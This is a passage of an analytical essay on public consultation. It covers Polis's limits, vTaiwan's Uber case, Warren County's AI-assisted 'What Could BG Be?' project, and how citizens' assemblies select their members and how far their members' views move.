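About 8.5% of participants came back for another session at least an hour later. The true figure may be higher, because Polis recognises people by a browser cookie and would count someone who switched from a phone to a laptop as a new participant. This weakness also makes it easier to create fake participants. Still, most people who vote on the first day probably never see the statements added later.

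These visits are too short to count as facilitated deliberation. A resident may learn something from seeing an unfamiliar view, but doesn't have to read background information or answer an objection. The votes are therefore closer to raw preferences than to considered views, unless the organizer adds meetings or other stages for discussing the results.

When a conversation has more statements, each one gets fewer votes. Gelauff estimates that 10% more statements led to only about 2% more votes per participant. At that rate, doubling the statements would produce about 14% more votes per person but roughly 43% fewer votes per statement. A convener therefore has to choose between hearing more ideas and learning reliably what people think of each one. Participants also cast slightly more votes when they could finish the list than when it was endless, perhaps because they wanted to complete it,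 although these conversations differed in other ways too.

The seven-vote rule also excludes many people. A quarter of participants cast six or fewer votes in their first session, and few returned. Most of them would not have appeared on the map, though a city might well count them when announcing how many residents took part.

### Whether a platform "finds" consensus

Accounts of Polis often describe agreement as something the platform discovers. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, a 2023 paper co-written by people behind the platform, credits it with finding common ground in thousands of conversations. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, goes further in *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*, describing residents of Bowling Green as having gained an understanding of "their collective will".

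But most Polis statements draw more agreement than disagreement. In Gelauff's data, this was true of 81.7% of the 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author. At that rate, a typical conversation with 128 statements would have about 105 such statements. A convener could therefore make residents of almost any city appear to agree by publishing only the ten most popular ones.

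The formula favors popular statements, so unpopular ones take longer to reach ten votes, but the figure was still 80.2% when Gelauff included statements with only one vote. The wording of the statements probably matters more. People may propose things they expect others to like, and voters may agree with any sentence that sounds reasonable. A convener could test this by showing a statement to a random half of participants and its opposite to the other half. If most people in both halves agreed, the result would reflect the wording more than residents' wishes.

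The 81.7% figure includes statements that fall well short of consensus, such as one with 35% agreeing, 30% disagreeing and 35% passing, so it does not prove that consensus on Polis is an illusion. High support in every group is harder to achieve, and it is more informative when the statement would place a burden on some people. For example, near-universal support for requiring drivers to buy insurance would be useful to a council, especially if drivers also supported it.

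### Uber in Taiwan

Much of Polis's reputation comes from one such case, vTaiwan. In 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. The government then asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers that had supported the protests, to build a way to consult the public. The volunteers created vTaiwan, a process that combines Polis with meetings between officials, companies and citizens.

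An early test on Uber shows how much a convener decides before anyone votes. The organisers deliberately asked a narrow question, according to Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister. They asked about people without a professional licence driving paying passengers in private cars, and left out larger arguments about Uber or the sharing economy. This made agreement more likely and kept the discussion close to something the transport ministry could regulate.

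Voting ran from 15 July to 15 August 2015. *Algorithmic empowerment* (Tseng, 2022) reports 1,737 participants, while g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* claims more than 4,000. The developers' analysis covers only 1,238 people and 98 of the nearly 200 statements, after moderation and the removal of people who cast few votes. The organisers had invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook, so the participants were not a random sample of Taiwan's population. The organisers told participants on the conversation's page, vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, that the system was meant to find groups and shared opinions, not to count how many people held each view.

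The software soon divided the voters into supporters and opponents of Uber, with about twice as many opponents. By the end, seven statements had almost universal support, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). Some were vague, such as one calling for a fair regulatory regime. Others were more specific, such as those calling for private passenger vehicles to be registered and for drivers to be free to join several fleets and platforms. Compulsory liability insurance also had broad support.

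The weighted formula cannot have produced this agreement, because Polis did not yet use it. MIT Technology Review credits the participants, who tried to write statements that would win votes from both sides. This is plausible, but only about 100 people wrote statements, and everyone else could only vote.

The wording of the statements clearly helped people agree. Small and colleagues report that opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxis could improve. Opponents and supporters disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated, but both wanted fair rules. The conversation may have found common ground, or it may have replaced difficult questions with easier ones. The support for insurance and registration favours the first reading, because these were real obligations.

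The vote then set the agenda for a meeting of Uber, taxi companies, officials and experts on 27 August. archive.tw's *UberX consultation* (2015) records a transport ministry official there speaking of wanting to listen as well as present the official position. *Conversation Networks* (2025) treats such facilitated discussions as just as vital to vTaiwan as Polis, since they supplied varied statements beforehand and turned shared ones into practical proposals afterwards. Any success therefore came from the whole process, so a city that copied only the website could not expect the same result.

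### What happened afterwards

The government did adopt rules along the lines that participants had agreed, but the dispute went on for years, although the usual account says it ended there. In December 2016, the legislature raised the fines for Uber drivers to the highest in the world, according to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017). Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned two months later after talks with the authorities, according to Toh's *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension* (2017).

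By 2019, Uber was working with rental-car companies, and the ministry proposed a rule to separate the rental-car business from the taxi business. Uber (2019) complained that officials had ignored 7,000 public comments when they passed it. The company had an interest in saying so, but its complaint shows that at least one main party did not consider the matter settled. The 2015 agreement that taxis should improve had not solved that problem either. In May 2019, a Taipei Times (2019) editorial was still calling for driver training and performance evaluations.

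Tseng, who interviewed participants and officials and observed the digital ministry's work in early 2018, blames the people who handled the results. The software at first showed four groups, centred on taxis, Uber, the government and passengers, but within two days it showed only two. Tseng sees this as a lost opportunity to discuss the livelihoods of taxi and Uber drivers instead of whether people were for or against Uber. Two moderators said they left minority opinions out of the presentations they prepared for face-to-face meetings. The ministry then stressed the demands of Uber's opponents, and Uber and taxi drivers protested in 2018 and 2019.

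The moderators' account is strong evidence that a platform can record dissent that decision-makers never hear. It is less clear that this omission caused the protests, because Uber has provoked conflict with taxi drivers in many countries. Some of the early concern for drivers also survived. While there were still four groups, the software highlighted a statement that drivers should be able to work for different companies, and a very similar statement was among the final seven.

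Using a representative survey of Taiwanese taxi drivers, Shr and Chang (2024) found that holding ride-hailing services to taxi-like safety and licensing standards, while letting their prices vary with demand, made taxi drivers better off. This suggests that the compromise worked for taxi drivers, but it does not show how passengers or Uber's drivers fared, or what the government would have done without vTaiwan.

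Claims about vTaiwan's wider influence also need care. According to g0v, vTaiwan had been used to discuss 26 cases by February 2018, and 80% of them had led to "decisive government action". Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit it with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, a much stronger claim. At least one celebrated case never became law. In 2016, about 450 people helped break a long deadlock over online alcohol sales, and the government put their suggestions into a draft bill, but a new administration then withdrew all pending bills.

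The government never had to follow vTaiwan's results. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* reports that the government could also decline to discuss an issue there, and that the process favoured educated people who were comfortable with technology.

vTaiwan still exists on a smaller scale. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes a group of five to seven active volunteers without direct government support, whose events attract about 50 people. They now use LLMs to summarise the opinions of each Polis group, and participants vote on whether the summaries are accurate. They have good reason to check. When the volunteers used AI to remove emotional language from people's statements about fraud, it changed a word that can simply mean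 "driver" into a phrase meaning "basic labor of the fraud gangsters".

### The case for Polis

Defenders of Polis can fairly reply that many of these faults are worse in other forms of public consultation. A public hearing also attracts an unrepresentative crowd, and few councils publish data that would let others measure its bias. Polis is free to use and needs few staff. It processes votes rather than language, so it worked in Chinese without changes. A small city that can't afford a citizens' assembly could use it to find out which concerns deserve a proper survey or a meeting.

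The lack of a reply button is another advantage. Tang argues that it removes much of the motivation for trolling, and RadicalxChange's *Taiwan Grassroots Digital Democracy That Works* makes a similar case about hate speech and abuse. People can still submit an abusive statement, but they cannot start an argument with others over it. The drawback is that nobody has to defend a view to someone who disagrees, which is also a weakness of AI mediators that keep participants apart.

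Open statements can also reveal that the convener asked the wrong question. On Join, a government platform that also uses Polis, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane people for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. Some were in favour, some were against and some thought caning was too lenient. They agreed on statements about preventing the crimes, which a yes-or-no poll on caning would have missed. Officials went on to consider measures such as alcohol locks for cars.

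The strongest reason is that outsiders can inspect Polis. Gelauff could study 119 conversations because conveners had published the votes, and could identify the routing error because the code was public. Small and colleagues had themselves disclosed an earlier fault that affected where the map placed people in heavily moderated conversations. A city that bought a closed product might never learn of such problems.

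Despite this openness, the routing error lasted 16 months, and the exported files still lack much of what an auditor needs. They seldom record when a convener rejected a statement, when the software recalculated the groups or what each participant saw. Gelauff recommends that conveners analyse the complete votes themselves after a conversation closes, using a method they have chosen deliberately. A city could do this at little cost and publish the results under several groupings, so that readers could see which points of agreement appear in all of them.

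## Bowling Green, Kentucky: from an open question to a county plan

In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, held a Polis conversation far larger than Taiwan's on Uber, and its officials are still turning the results into plans. A population forecast prompted the exercise. The local chamber of commerce expects the county to grow from about 143,000 residents to 233,000 by 2050, which is like adding a second Bowling Green, the county seat. Doug Gorman became judge-executive, the county's top elected official, at the start of 2023. That summer, more than 40 local leaders met to imagine the county at twice its size, according to *The BG 2050 Initiative* (2026), the county strategic plan that followed.

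By the end of 2024, about 100 volunteers were working in eight groups on subjects such as housing, infrastructure, public health and tourism. Innovation Engine, a local strategy firm, organised them for the county. Most of the volunteers came from businesses, public agencies, schools and charities. Only three people appear in the plan's membership lists simply as a "local resident".

Gorman wanted each of these leaders to ask four or five people they knew for ideas. Then Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, contacted him, as Woodruff and Carlson report in *How a Kentucky community is using AI*. Jigsaw, which had built the AI tool Sensemaker to analyse large amounts of information, suggested asking the whole county. Because Jigsaw both proposed the project and supplied the AI, there is reason to be careful with its own account of how well the project went. About 2,000 people in Bowling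 Green had already joined a Polis conversation in 2018, according to The Computational Democracy Project.

### A million votes on 3,940 ideas

The new conversation, What Could BG Be?, opened on 14 February 2025. People were asked what they wanted to see in their community over the next 25 years. Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* (2025), the public report on the results, records 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes over 33 days.

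By 7 March, people had submitted about 5,500 statements and moderators had removed more than a third of them, leaving nearly 3,500, according to *BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025). They removed statements mainly because they repeated others, and removing this many is not unusual in a long Polis conversation. The site stopped taking new statements on 10 March and kept the last week for voting. The final list had 3,940 ideas.

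Removing duplicates saves voters' time, but the number of ideas left on a topic then shows how varied people's suggestions were, not how many people cared. Gorman blurred this distinction in Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*. He noted that residents had 330 ideas for entertainment venues and activities, more than for any other topic, and said such data could transform how the county sets priorities. Roads and traffic had 209 ideas, but a thousand drivers with the same complaint about one road might add only one idea to the list, while 50 people with different tastes in entertainment might add 50.

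The votes are a better guide, but the average participant voted on only 131 ideas, about 3% of the total. At the pace of a typical Polis session, voting on every idea would have taken more than nine hours. The average idea received about 263 votes, and some received far fewer. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025) lists several ideas that nobody disagreed with, including one to beautify Old Louisville Road, with 58 votes in favour, and one to support the expansion of the Shake Rag district, with 28.

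Unanimity among 28 people is weaker evidence than it seems. If 90% of participants who had a view supported an idea, a random 28 of them would all agree about one time in 19. With almost 4,000 ideas on the list, such unanimity could occur often by chance. The routing error in Polis began in March 2025, so an idea's chance of being shown to voters may have changed partway through the conversation.

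### What Sensemaker added

Sensemaker used Google's Gemini model to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and to write summaries. StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback* reports that Sensemaker also ranked highlights by how much people agreed or disagreed, and that it finished in minutes. Sam Ford, who co-founded Innovation Engine, told StateScoop that the more successful a consultation is, the harder it is to use, because it draws more answers than anyone can make sense of.

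A mistake by the AI can change which ideas a busy official notices, but not how many people supported them, because the percentages come from the votes. The overview of "equity and inclusion" in *We Asked. You answered* mentions immigrants and refugees, cultural diversity, economic empowerment, accessibility and racial equity. It omits LGBTQ+ support, although Sensemaker had put 21 ideas under that heading, as many as under racial equity and more than the 18 each under accessibility and economic empowerment.

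The common topics Ford had listed included a local Fairness Ordinance, which is what Kentuckians call a law against discrimination over sexual orientation or gender identity. The subject appears as a heading in the report's chart of subtopics, but neither the overview nor the strategic plan mentions it.

Innovation Engine did give readers ways to catch such gaps. It marked the AI-written summaries with an asterisk, warned people to verify the conclusions before using them for decisions, and promised to publish the full data set. This makes its findings much easier to check than those of most public hearings.

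### Officials' case

Fewer than 200 people normally attend the county's public meetings and hearings, Gorman says in the National Association of Counties' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*. He told PBS that a town hall might attract 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. The online conversation reached about 40 times as many people as the better-attended meetings, and officials heard what residents liked as well as what they opposed.

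Gorman also values the anonymity. He could not tell who had proposed an idea or which party they supported, so he had to judge it on its merits. Voters could not tell either, so they may have supported ideas from neighbours they would normally argue with.

Laura Torres, a homeowner with children, told PBS that people could take part before work or during a lunch break. She was one of four participants in the broadcast. The other three, a farmer, a shop owner and the founder of a charity for refugees, also praised the project or described the problems it was meant to address. The strategic plan lists all three as volunteers, so their enthusiasm may be sincere, but they were not judging the project as outsiders.

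Google's figures need similar care. In a customer story about a tool it supplied, Google Cloud reports that 83% of local residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan, and that the tool saved an average of 28 days of work. The story gives no sample size. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* attributes the 83% to participants, who had already chosen to take part. In either case, the plan had not been written when respondents predicted it would be better.

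### One in ten, or one in eighteen

The 7,890 participants equal about 5.5% of the county's population of 143,000, or one person in 18. Officials and journalists often say that one in ten residents took part, as Gorman and Yasmin Green, Jigsaw's chief executive, did in the Washington Examiner's *Coastal elites talk AI. Middle America puts it to work*. That figure divides the participants by the population of Bowling Green, about 76,000, although the invitation covered the whole county. Even 5.5% may be too high, because the site welcomed anyone who "lives, works, or spends time" in the county, which includes commuters and visitors who are not residents.

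Turnout of 5.5% would be no problem if the participants resembled everyone else, but nobody can check because the organisers stored no demographic data. Darshana Narayanan, who managed the project on the ground for the Computational Democracy Project, acknowledged during the conversation that this made it hard to know who was missing. She and others were trying to reach rural residents, immigrants and people from different social backgrounds. NACo describes volunteers canvassing soup kitchens, flea markets and international grocery stores, and library iPads being sent to areas with less access to technology.

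That is more effort than most consultations make, and it may have worked, but the county cannot say whether 20 or 500 refugees took part. Vital City's *Mayor Mamdani, Here's What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice* describes the city as having one of the highest refugee populations per head in the country. Asking about age or neighbourhood might have put some people off, but the organisers could have made such questions optional and still learned something about who took part.

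### What 80% agreement could mean for the county

Suppose 80% of participants support an idea. If all of them live in the county and all voted on it, support in the whole county is:

county support = 0.055 × 80% + 0.945 × u

Here u is the level of support among people who did not take part. If none of them like the idea, u is zero and county support is about 4%. If all of them like it, county support is about 99%. The votes alone cannot narrow that range.

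A random sample of 400 residents would give a much narrower range than the volunteers did, with one-twentieth as many people. If 80% of the sample agreed, the usual 95% margin of error would be about four points either way, so support in the county would probably be between 76% and 84%. To get a worst-case range that narrow from volunteers, the county would need about 92% of its residents to take part. Refusals also make real surveys less accurate, but pollsters know whom they invited and can compare those who replied with the rest of the population.

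The range is even wider for a typical idea, because only about 263 people voted on it. But the number of votes was not the conversation's weakness, since a random sample of that many county residents would have had a margin of error of about five points.

The true figure is probably far from both 4% and 99%. For support to be 4%, every nonparticipant would have to reject an idea that 80% of participants wanted, though both groups use the same roads and hospitals. An idea with 80% support among participants would have majority support in the county if about 48% of nonparticipants agreed, and it is hard to imagine fewer than that supporting a proposal to ease traffic.

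For other ideas, a large gap is plausible. People who visit a website about the town's future may be more interested in museums and bike lanes than those who don't. Some residents may have stayed away because they distrust the county government or oppose growth altogether. If 45% of non-participants supported an idea, county-wide support would be 47%, and if 75% did, it would be 75%. In both cases, county-wide support is almost the same as support among non-participants, which the conversation could not measure however many more votes its participants cast.

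### Agreement without a price

Gorman was struck by how much people agreed. He told Google that well over half the ideas had an agreement rate above 80%. Woodruff and Carlson presented this as a sign that Americans are less divided than they seem.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Most Polis statements attract more agreement than disagreement, and participants in this conversation were invited to make wishes without being told the cost. Early favourites included supporting farmers and keeping Bowling Green a safe place to raise a family, which few people would vote against.

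The county's planners later found that support weakened when statements dealt with costs or methods. Residents liked bike lanes and trails, but were more divided about projects that needed large tax increases or took space from cars. They agreed that the county needed more affordable housing and disagreed about rent regulation. They also wanted to protect farmland and have more homes. Building on vacant sites in town may make both possible, but the county would have to work out how many homes would fit there.

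These findings help a council see where it can assume goodwill and where to expect disagreement. But clicking "agree" on a trail does not mean agreeing to pay for it.

### From the votes to the strategic plan

In April 2025, MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* concluded that the real test would be whether the government acted on the results. The first evidence came on 30 April 2026, when the volunteers' strategic plan went before the county's governing body, the Fiscal Court.

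The eight groups had spent the summer and autumn of 2025 reviewing the public's ideas and combining them with their own. Each group wrote a report, and Innovation Engine merged the reports into nine priority initiatives, guided by a six-member steering committee. The committee included Gorman and his deputy, Bowling Green's mayor and city manager, and one person each from the planning commission and the chamber of commerce.

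Some popular ideas survived this process and others disappeared.

| Idea | Response from participants | Place in the strategic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Redevelop the riverfront | More than 80% positive | A named investment |
| Attract more medical specialists | Nearly unanimous | Named, with a list of specialties |
| Preserve historic buildings | Nearly unanimous | Named, with zoning limits and restoration funds |
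| Ease traffic on Scottsville Road | High consensus in early results | Absent |
| Build more sidewalks | Overwhelming support | Absent by name, though the plan includes greenways and "non-car transport" |

Scottsville Road is the most surprising omission from the strategic plan, since it had its own heading in the public report. The word "traffic" appears in the plan only in a passage on bourbon tourism, about bringing customers to restaurants and shops. Flooding also had a heading in the public report and is missing from the plan.

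There may be good reasons for this. Other bodies share responsibility for roads and drainage, and the City County Planning Commission's *Reflection on 2025* (2026) describes a separate long-range transport plan and stricter rules for new subdivisions after recent floods. The WKU Herald reported that more than 100 "listening partners", including the president of the local university, were also due to receive the data and could use it as they liked. Any of these bodies or partners might still take up an idea that the volunteers dropped.

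But the strategic plan contains no explanation of what the groups left out, and no vote figures for what they kept. It includes a larger convention centre and hotel, and a bigger role for Bowling Green on Kentucky's Bourbon Trail. Readers can't tell from the plan whether residents liked these projects or whether the idea came mainly from volunteers who work in tourism. The groups could have fixed this by listing the votes for and against the closest matching ideas beside each proposal, and by adding a short list of popular ideas they had rejected, with reasons.

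### The riverfront

The riverfront project, which officials usually cite as proof that the conversation mattered, was well under way before anyone voted. Gorman told Google that the county had used the results to open talks with the federal government about funding. But the city won a $750,000 federal grant for the park in 2022 and agreed to add $1.5 million, according to MKSK's *Bowling Green Riverfront Park Master Planning*. It unveiled a master plan in January 2024 after eight years of work, according to WKU Public Radio's *Bowling Green unveils master plan for Riverfront Park* (2024). City staff presented designs for a whitewater course there two weeks before the conversation opened, and the next budget set aside another $4 million, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *Riverfront Park moves ahead with $4M allocation* (2025).

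Gorman acknowledged this history to NACo, saying that the conversation had affirmed and refined existing plans, and that the county was exploring an amphitheatre by the river because of what people said. Confirming existing plans can help to win a grant or keep a project going. But it is weak evidence that residents can change a government's mind, because the county would probably have built a riverfront park anyway. A better test would be whether the county acts on a popular idea that officials had not planned or did not like.

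The 80% figure also covers different visions of the river. Planners found that residents wanted access to the water, paddling and connected walks, put nature first, and had mixed feelings about large entertainment projects. The strategic plan describes a riverfront with restaurants, bars and music alongside recreation, and presents it as a driver of growth. Someone who voted with the nature-first vision in mind might be unhappy to see their vote used to support the plan's version.

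### The Consensus Index and the "AI capital"

The strategic plan lists ambitions, but the county's comprehensive plan, which guides land use and zoning, will matter more to anyone who wants to build a house or stop a subdivision. To prepare for the comprehensive plan, the planning commission's staff worked with Innovation Engine to re-sort all the votes into the categories such a plan uses, according to the City County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026). They finished this preferences analysis in spring 2026, after the volunteer groups submitted their reports, so it probably had little influence on the strategic plan.

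The analysis uses a Consensus Index, which measures how evenly support or opposition is spread across clusters of respondents rather than just how popular an idea is. It classifies each set of related ideas as broad positive consensus, shared negative sentiment, or polarisation. Polis's score for shared opinions serves a similar purpose. The index also records what people reject, which the strategic plan omits.

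The planners describe the index's classes in words, without a formula or cut-off points, so an outsider could not recalculate them. The clusters are presumably Polis's groups of like-minded voters. The planners call similar levels of support across the clusters "cross-community" agreement, but an idea with such support could still be unpopular with most renters or in a whole neighbourhood. Some volunteers who had helped write the strategic plan also sat on the committee that checked how planners interpreted the data.

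Participants were only mildly positive about branding Bowling Green as a technology hub and tended to dislike calling it an "AI capital", which is awkward for a project so closely associated with Google. They were much keener on better-paid jobs and small businesses. The strategic plan doesn't use the label, although it proposes training in AI skills and shared laboratories with AI and robotics.

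Residents' dislike of the slogan doesn't show what they think of AI in general or of data centres. In June 2026, the city commission voted 3–2 against a six-month moratorium on data centres, according to Autry (2026), in *Bowling Green leaders consider data center regulations, reject moratorium*. The votes about branding in the 2025 conversation are not fair grounds for accusing the majority of ignoring that conversation, or for defending the majority's decision.

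### The next round

The planning commission expects to finish the comprehensive plan by the end of 2027. Its staff and Innovation Engine are drafting goals with members of the volunteer groups, and they scheduled face-to-face meetings and online surveys for August to December 2026. Residents will then be able to react to specific policies for specific places, which the open question of 2025 did not allow. If anyone can take part, though, it will still be uncertain what the residents who don't take part want.

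Jigsaw has already tried a different way of recruiting in its national follow-up, We the People. The follow-up is a joint project with the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project*. It began in September 2025 with questions about freedom and equality. An AI asked people to say more about their answers and the experiences behind them, and participants could then read and react to what others had written.

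The pollster Scott Rasmussen says in KET's *"What Could BG Be" Goes Nationwide* that the roughly 2,500 participants were chosen at random, five from every congressional district, and that the organisers balanced the national sample by age, race, education, political party and other characteristics. This deals with the main weakness of the Bowling Green conversation for the country as a whole, but not for Warren County, because each person in a group of five counts for 20 percentage points. The county would need its own random sample, and about 400 people would be enough to test the few dozen ideas its land-use plan will depend on.

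## Citizens' assemblies: random selection, changed minds and the use of AI

A survey of 400 randomly chosen residents would give Warren County a good picture of what people think now. A citizens' assembly is meant to show what they would think after studying the question. It also begins with a lottery, but organisers choose the members in two stages, so selection is less random than the word "lottery" suggests.

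Suppose a city posts 10,000 invitations to random addresses and 400 people volunteer, a response rate of 4%. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives 2% to 5% as the typical range. The organisers then draw 40 members from these volunteers, using quotas to make the panel match the population on age, sex, education and area.

Matching corrects imbalances in the characteristics it covers. Suppose 35% of the city's adults have a degree but 60% of the 400 volunteers do. A simple draw for 40 seats would select about 24 graduates, but the quota allows only 14. Under the quota, the 240 graduate volunteers have an average chance of selection of about 6%, and the 160 others have about 16%.

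Matching a panel to the census does not correct for differences in willingness to take part. Suppose half of the city trusts the council, and 6% of these people reply to the letter compared with 2% of everyone else. Three quarters of the volunteers will then be people who trust the council. If trust has nothing to do with age, sex, education or area, a panel of 40 that matches the census will still have about 30 members who trust the council, when it should have 20. Posting more letters would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) similarly complains that quotas only supposedly compensate for a very unrepresentative group of volunteers.

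Organisers can also ask volunteers about their attitudes and set quotas based on the answers. The UK's 2020 climate assembly matched its 108 members to the population on attitudes to climate change as well as the usual demographics, according to *Creating pathways to just and sustainable food systems with citizen assemblies*. This is an improvement, but a sceptic who volunteers may still differ from one who ignores the invitation.

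Quotas can also miss combinations of characteristics, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out. A panel with 20 older women and 20 younger men is half female and half young, but has no young women.

### Choosing among the volunteers

It can be hard to find a panel that meets six or seven sets of quotas at once. Older selection software added members one at a time, choosing each to avoid breaking a quota later. It usually found a panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being selected.

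Flanigan and colleagues tested one such program, called LEGACY, on data from ten real assemblies. The assembly with the most volunteers chose 110 members from 1,727, an average chance of 6.4%, but at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.03% or less. The people LEGACY was least likely to choose tended to have many characteristics that were common among the volunteers. An example might be an older graduate from a district where many people replied. Such people are more likely to volunteer, but not by nearly enough to offset their lower chance of selection. Across the ten assemblies, the least likely volunteer typically had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To offset that, they would have to be more than 100 times as likely to reply as an average citizen, which is impossible when the average reply rate is 2% or more.

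Their replacement, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as the quotas permit, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. It builds a collection of panels that meet the quotas, gives each a probability and draws one. In the same assembly of 110, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%. For one assembly in Michigan, the researchers turned the result into a public lottery by numbering 1,000 panels from 000 to 999 and using lottery machines to draw the three digits. Volunteers could look up beforehand how many of the panels they were on, so they could check their own chances instead of relying on a promise that the software was fair.

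*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN is vulnerable to volunteers who misreport their characteristics, because it raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones. In the invented city, a graduate who hid their degree would nearly triple their chance of a place. An alternative that limits the highest chances often leaves many people with no chance.

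*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) aims instead to make every valid panel equally likely. The idea is easy to explain to a council: organisers draw 40 names, check the quotas, and start again until a draw meets them all. Doing this would take far too long, so the researchers' software uses shortcuts, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Volunteers' chances of selection are less equal than under LEXIMIN, but the panels tend to contain more varied combinations of characteristics. When the researchers removed one set of quotas, such as age, the panels were also more likely to meet it by chance. For a city, this may be worth some inequality between volunteers, since organisers are unlikely to think of every characteristic that matters.

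All of these programs are fair only to people who volunteered, and they cannot make members turn up. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropouts from 25 assemblies, 22 in Canada and three in the United States. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Organizers usually keep substitutes ready. The paper's method uses past dropout rates to choose the substitutes who would best restore the balance. In tests on real data, it outperformed existing practice with fewer substitutes, but it cannot make up for groups missing from the original volunteers.

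### How far views move

Deliberative polls provide better evidence of changed minds than most assemblies do, because they ask participants the same questions before and after. In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 US voters together for a long weekend called America in One Room, and surveyed a control group who stayed home. Among the Republicans who attended, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US fell from 79% to 40%.

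A control group helps rule out the possibility that people changed their minds because of the news that month. But, as in the deliberative polls on antimicrobial resistance, it cannot separate the effect of the information from that of the discussion. Deliberation does not always shift opinion much. In the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, opinion moved on asylum but not on Brexit.

A council also needs to know whether other residents would share the changed view if they had the same opportunity. Nobody can test that directly, but the whole electorate has later voted on the proposals of a few assemblies.

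| Assembly and proposal | Support among members | Support among voters |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004: new electoral system | 95% | 58% |
| Ontario, 2007: new electoral system | 92% | 37% |
| Ireland, 2013: same-sex marriage | 79% | 62% |
| Ireland, 2017: abortion without restriction as to reason | 64% | 66% |

The comparison is rough because a third of the Irish body that considered marriage were politicians, and the abortion referendum asked voters to remove a constitutional ban, which is a slightly different question. Still, the Irish members' votes were a reasonably good guide to the electorate's, unlike the Canadian members'. Deliberation could explain the Canadian gap, since British Columbia's members studied electoral systems for most of a year and few voters did. Self-selection could explain it equally well, because people who volunteer to spend a year on electoral systems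 may already want to change them.

### Whether a second assembly would agree

The two Canadian assemblies nearly repeated the same exercise. Each had to decide whether its province should replace its electoral system. Both rejected the existing system by huge margins, but nearly all of British Columbia's members wanted voters to rank candidates in districts with several seats, while nearly all of Ontario's wanted local members plus additional members from party lists. This was not a controlled experiment, because the provinces, teachers and dates differed. But it gives a council reason to be more confident in an assembly's judgment that something should change than in the specific change it recommends.

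Chance alone would make small assemblies differ. In Snohomish County, a recommendation needed 80% support, which means 24 votes if all 29 members voted. Suppose the members were a perfect random sample of residents, and each made up their mind independently. This is how often a recommendation would pass, depending on how many residents would support it after the same three weekends:

| Support among all residents after deliberation | Chance of passing |
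|---|---|
| 70% | 9% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 85% | 74% |
| 95% | More than 99% |

At 85% support, two such assemblies would reach different results about four times in ten. The near-unanimous recommendations would probably pass again, but the results for those close to the threshold might change. Real members influence one another, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, told Greene Barrett that different small groups in the assembly came up with similar ideas, which suggested to her that those ideas would have broad appeal. But the groups had heard the same speakers, and the facilitators kept moving people between tables. A stronger test of repeatability would use two separate panels with different speakers and facilitators, at roughly twice the cost.

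### Snohomish County's three weekends

Civic Genius took the addresses for its 15,000 letters from the voter file and tax records, and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Reports of the assembly's size differ because the organisers chose 40 people, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations, according to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. The assembly therefore lost more than a quarter of a group chosen for its balance. Greene Barrett lists age, gender, race or ethnicity and geography as the characteristics that members reflected, but not attitude to AI, which was probably the characteristic most closely related to the question.

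The members spent the first weekend, in early May 2026, hearing from experts and studying the county's existing AI tools. Some were surprised that one of these tools helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, including one in which a caller with a heart attack had to deal with an obtuse AI operator. They then pinned draft proposals to the walls and commented on them with sticky notes. On the last weekend, 6 and 7 June, they edited the proposals on screens at their tables and voted.

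Critics of assemblies often worry that whoever chooses the question and the speakers can steer the answer. Here the speakers included academics in technology and law, a former prime minister of Norway, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company concerned with government purchasing. No county employees spoke, so the members heard from people with a business interest in government technology but not from those who use it in the county's offices. A county spokesperson told KNKX that the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. But several members wanted to question the people they were writing rules for, and Councilmember Nate Nehring had recommended sending staff from the IT department. Civic Marketplace's chief executive later praised the members' searching questions in an article that Greene Barrett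 wrote in partnership with the company.

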